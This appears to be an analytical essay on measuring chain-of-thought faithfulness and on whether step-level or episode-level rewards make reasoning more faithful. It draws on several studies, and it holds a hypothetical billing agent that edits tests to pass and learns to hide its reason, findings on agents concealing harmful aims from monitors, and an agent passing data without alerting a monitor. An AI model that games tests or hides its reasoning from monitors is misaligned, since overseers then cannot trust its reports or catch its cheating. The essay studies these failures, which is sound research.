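When researchers check for consistency instead of deleting text, smaller units make models look less faithful. Han and colleagues rescored two models by requiring every pair of neighbouring steps to be consistent, instead of treating the reasoning as one block. One model's faithfulness score fell from 58.5% to 30.7%, and the other's from 73.3% to 47.2%. Checking each pair gives a model more chances to fail, just as more checks give a live monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

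Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same test and on the same unit. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) adds that tests of the whole reasoning don't show how much a model depends on each step.

### What Uesato and colleagues measured in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision for language models. It measured whether the stated reasoning was valid. The study trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For outcome supervision, the model wrote many solutions and then trained on those that reached the correct answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

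Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each model in the table, annotators checked the steps of its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained at least one major mistake.

| Training | How one solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
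|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from an outcome-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

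Outcome and process supervision led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but process supervision led to fewer reasoning errors. The paper's best-known result, a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, does not directly compare the two, because the 14.0% comes from an earlier and larger model, PaLM-540B, and the model that reached 3.4% used a reward model trained on outcomes. In the like-for-like comparisons, the error rate was 19.8% with outcome supervision against 11.4% with process supervision, and 12.4% against 3.5% or 4.4%. These figures are also noisy, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

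The outcome-trained reward model was surprisingly good at judging steps. It was trained to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result from mathematics may not hold in other domains, where a bad step is more likely to help produce a good result.

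An example from Uesato and colleagues shows why reasoning errors don't measure faithfulness. A model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The reasoning counted as incorrect, although the model may have reached 12 through the arithmetic it wrote. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

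### Writing what the scorer likes

The safety case for process supervision depends on the assumption that rewarding good reasoning makes a model reason well. But the judge sees only the written reasoning, so a model can also raise its score by changing how it describes what it does.

Suppose the billing agent edits the test in all eight of its attempts, and every attempt passes. In four, it writes that it is changing the expected total to make the test pass, and the judge scores the reasoning 0.1. In the other four, it writes that the old total is out of date, and the judge scores that 0.8. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the four that admit the reason get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Because the edit appears in all eight, the advantages applied to it cancel out. Training teaches the agent to stop admitting why it edits the test, without making the edit any less likely.

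This can happen at any unit if the judge reads the reasoning. In the example, each attempt gets a single score. Scoring each step would put the penalty directly on the candid sentence, which might teach the agent to drop it sooner. But a judge that recognised the edit as cheating and penalised the edit itself would also discourage the cheating.

Several findings make it plausible that step scores could teach a model to hide its real reason for an answer, though none shows that this happened. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, rates learned reward models as easier to exploit than fixed rules. Models trained on summed step scores learned to think without solving, and the ordinarily trained agent in MONA's loan experiment learned to pass along a nationality without alerting a monitor. Han and colleagues applied a published reward for reasoning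 steps to outputs from four DeepSeek models. The reward averaged 0.63 for outputs that held a consistent position and 0.67 for those that didn't, so it gave no general preference to consistent reasoning.

### Scoring only the result

Training changes an agent's reasoning even when the reasoning isn't scored. GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so it also reinforces any misleading explanation that came before the right result. The same network also usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if a judge of final answers rewards the agent for leaving out awkward facts, the agent may start leaving them out of its reasoning too.

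To try to limit this spread, developers could apply penalties for an answer's wording only to the answer's tokens, while still rewarding the reasoning when it leads to a correct result. They could also have one model reason and another write the answer. Neither method would stop training from reinforcing misleading reasoning when the result is correct.

Han and colleagues compared the faithfulness of released versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format.

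| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | Not reported |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. But applying reinforcement learning directly to MiMo's base model hardly changed faithfulness, so outcome rewards don't always lower it. The 10 to 14 point drop conflicts with Basu and Chakraborty's claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more faithful. However, the two studies used different models and tests, and Basu and Chakraborty's claim rests in large part on the doubtful o4-mini figures.

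*GRACE* (2026) found a similar drawback using a different measure, a score for how faithful each step is to a supplied text. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on task results improved its answers but lowered this score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a PRM trained to judge the same property raised the score and improved the answers further. In *FaithRL* (2026), step-level rewards raised the share of steps supported by evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO made no meaningful difference. Both papers call their measures faithfulness, but support from a text or a reference solution is closer to validity as defined here.

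### Rewarding the use of evidence

Of these studies, *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing units. The researchers trained two small Qwen models to answer medical questions using searches. They worked with clinicians on criteria for five parts of the job: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. After automatic refinement, 15 yes-or-no criteria remained, and a language model judged the reasoning against them.

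In the step-level version, each step answered only for the criteria relevant to it. A first search, for example, got no credit or blame for how the agent later appraised the evidence. The method also compared each step with steps that other attempts had taken in similar situations. The advantage of step k in attempt i was

Aᵢ,ₖ = Aᵢ(outcome) + 0.05 × Aᵢ,ₖ(process)

The alternative gave process feedback to each episode as a whole. The criteria scores below are averages over the five parts of the job.

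| Reward | Correct answers, 1.7B model | Criteria score, 1.7B | Correct answers, 4B model | Criteria score, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.0% | Not reported | 56.5% | Not reported |
| Outcome, plus process feedback per episode | 41.5% | 40.0 | 56.8% | 42.2 |
| Outcome, plus process feedback per step | 47.8% | 47.4 | 61.2% | 50.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from assigning feedback to steps. Comparing similar steps while still giving feedback on the whole episode improved performance only a little. Step feedback still beat episode feedback, by 3.3 and 2.4 points, when the models had first trained on worked examples.

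FaithMed's criteria measure how well the written reasoning seeks, cites and applies evidence, as judged by a language model, but not whether the evidence determined the answer. A model might recognise a disease from memory, then find and discuss the right passage. It would score well even if it would have given the same answer without searching. The scores may also partly reflect skill at satisfying the judge, since the training reward used the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to meet the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

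Basu and Chakraborty propose dropping a reasoning step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. This reward could make the model fragile by discouraging it from checking a result in a second way, since such checks make each step less necessary. Basu and Chakraborty tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems, but they reported only the training rewards and did not repeat the deletion test after training.

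### Reading long reasoning whole or in parts

The same choice of unit arises when monitors read an agent's reasoning. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on agents that concealed a harmful aim. Monitors that judged parts of the record separately could miss an aim spread across harmless-looking actions, while those that read the whole record at once could miss important details. Combining a judgement of the whole with judgements of selected parts worked best, catching 74% of harmful episodes at a 5% false-positive rate. A simpler way of combining the same two readings gave most of the improvement.

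Choosing a better unit of oversight can only partly make up for misleading text. When the agents concealed their aim, an ordinary monitor that read their reasoning did worse than one that was given only their actions.

### An experiment that varies only the unit

FaithMed shows that step-level feedback can improve the visible use of evidence more than episode-level feedback does. Han and colleagues show that models can become less faithful after outcome training, but they didn't compare this with training on step scores. Neither study changed only the unit of a reward and then tested what caused the models' answers, so the claim that step scores make reasoning less faithful than episode scores remains untested.

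Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of the billing agent on the same tasks and rewarding each for passing the original tests. The first copy would get no other reward. For the second and third, the same judge would score every reasoning step. The second would receive each score at the step being scored, and the third would receive the average of its step scores as a single reward for the whole episode. The judge's scores would carry the same total weight in both.

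Afterwards, the researchers would give each copy new tasks with and without a misleading hint, such as a colleague's note that the total should be $60. If the note changes an agent's total from $45 to $60, faithful reasoning should mention the note. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses a similar case to illustrate unfaithful reasoning. The researchers would also run deletion tests with cuts of several sizes and have a different judge check validity.

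Suppose the copy without reasoning scores mentions the note in 60% of the cases where the note influenced it. If both of the other copies mention it in only 40%, scoring the reasoning reduced faithfulness and the unit made no difference. If only the copy with separate step rewards falls to 40%, the finer unit caused the drop. If that copy rises to 80% while the one with averaged scores stays at 60%, finer rewards made the reasoning more faithful.
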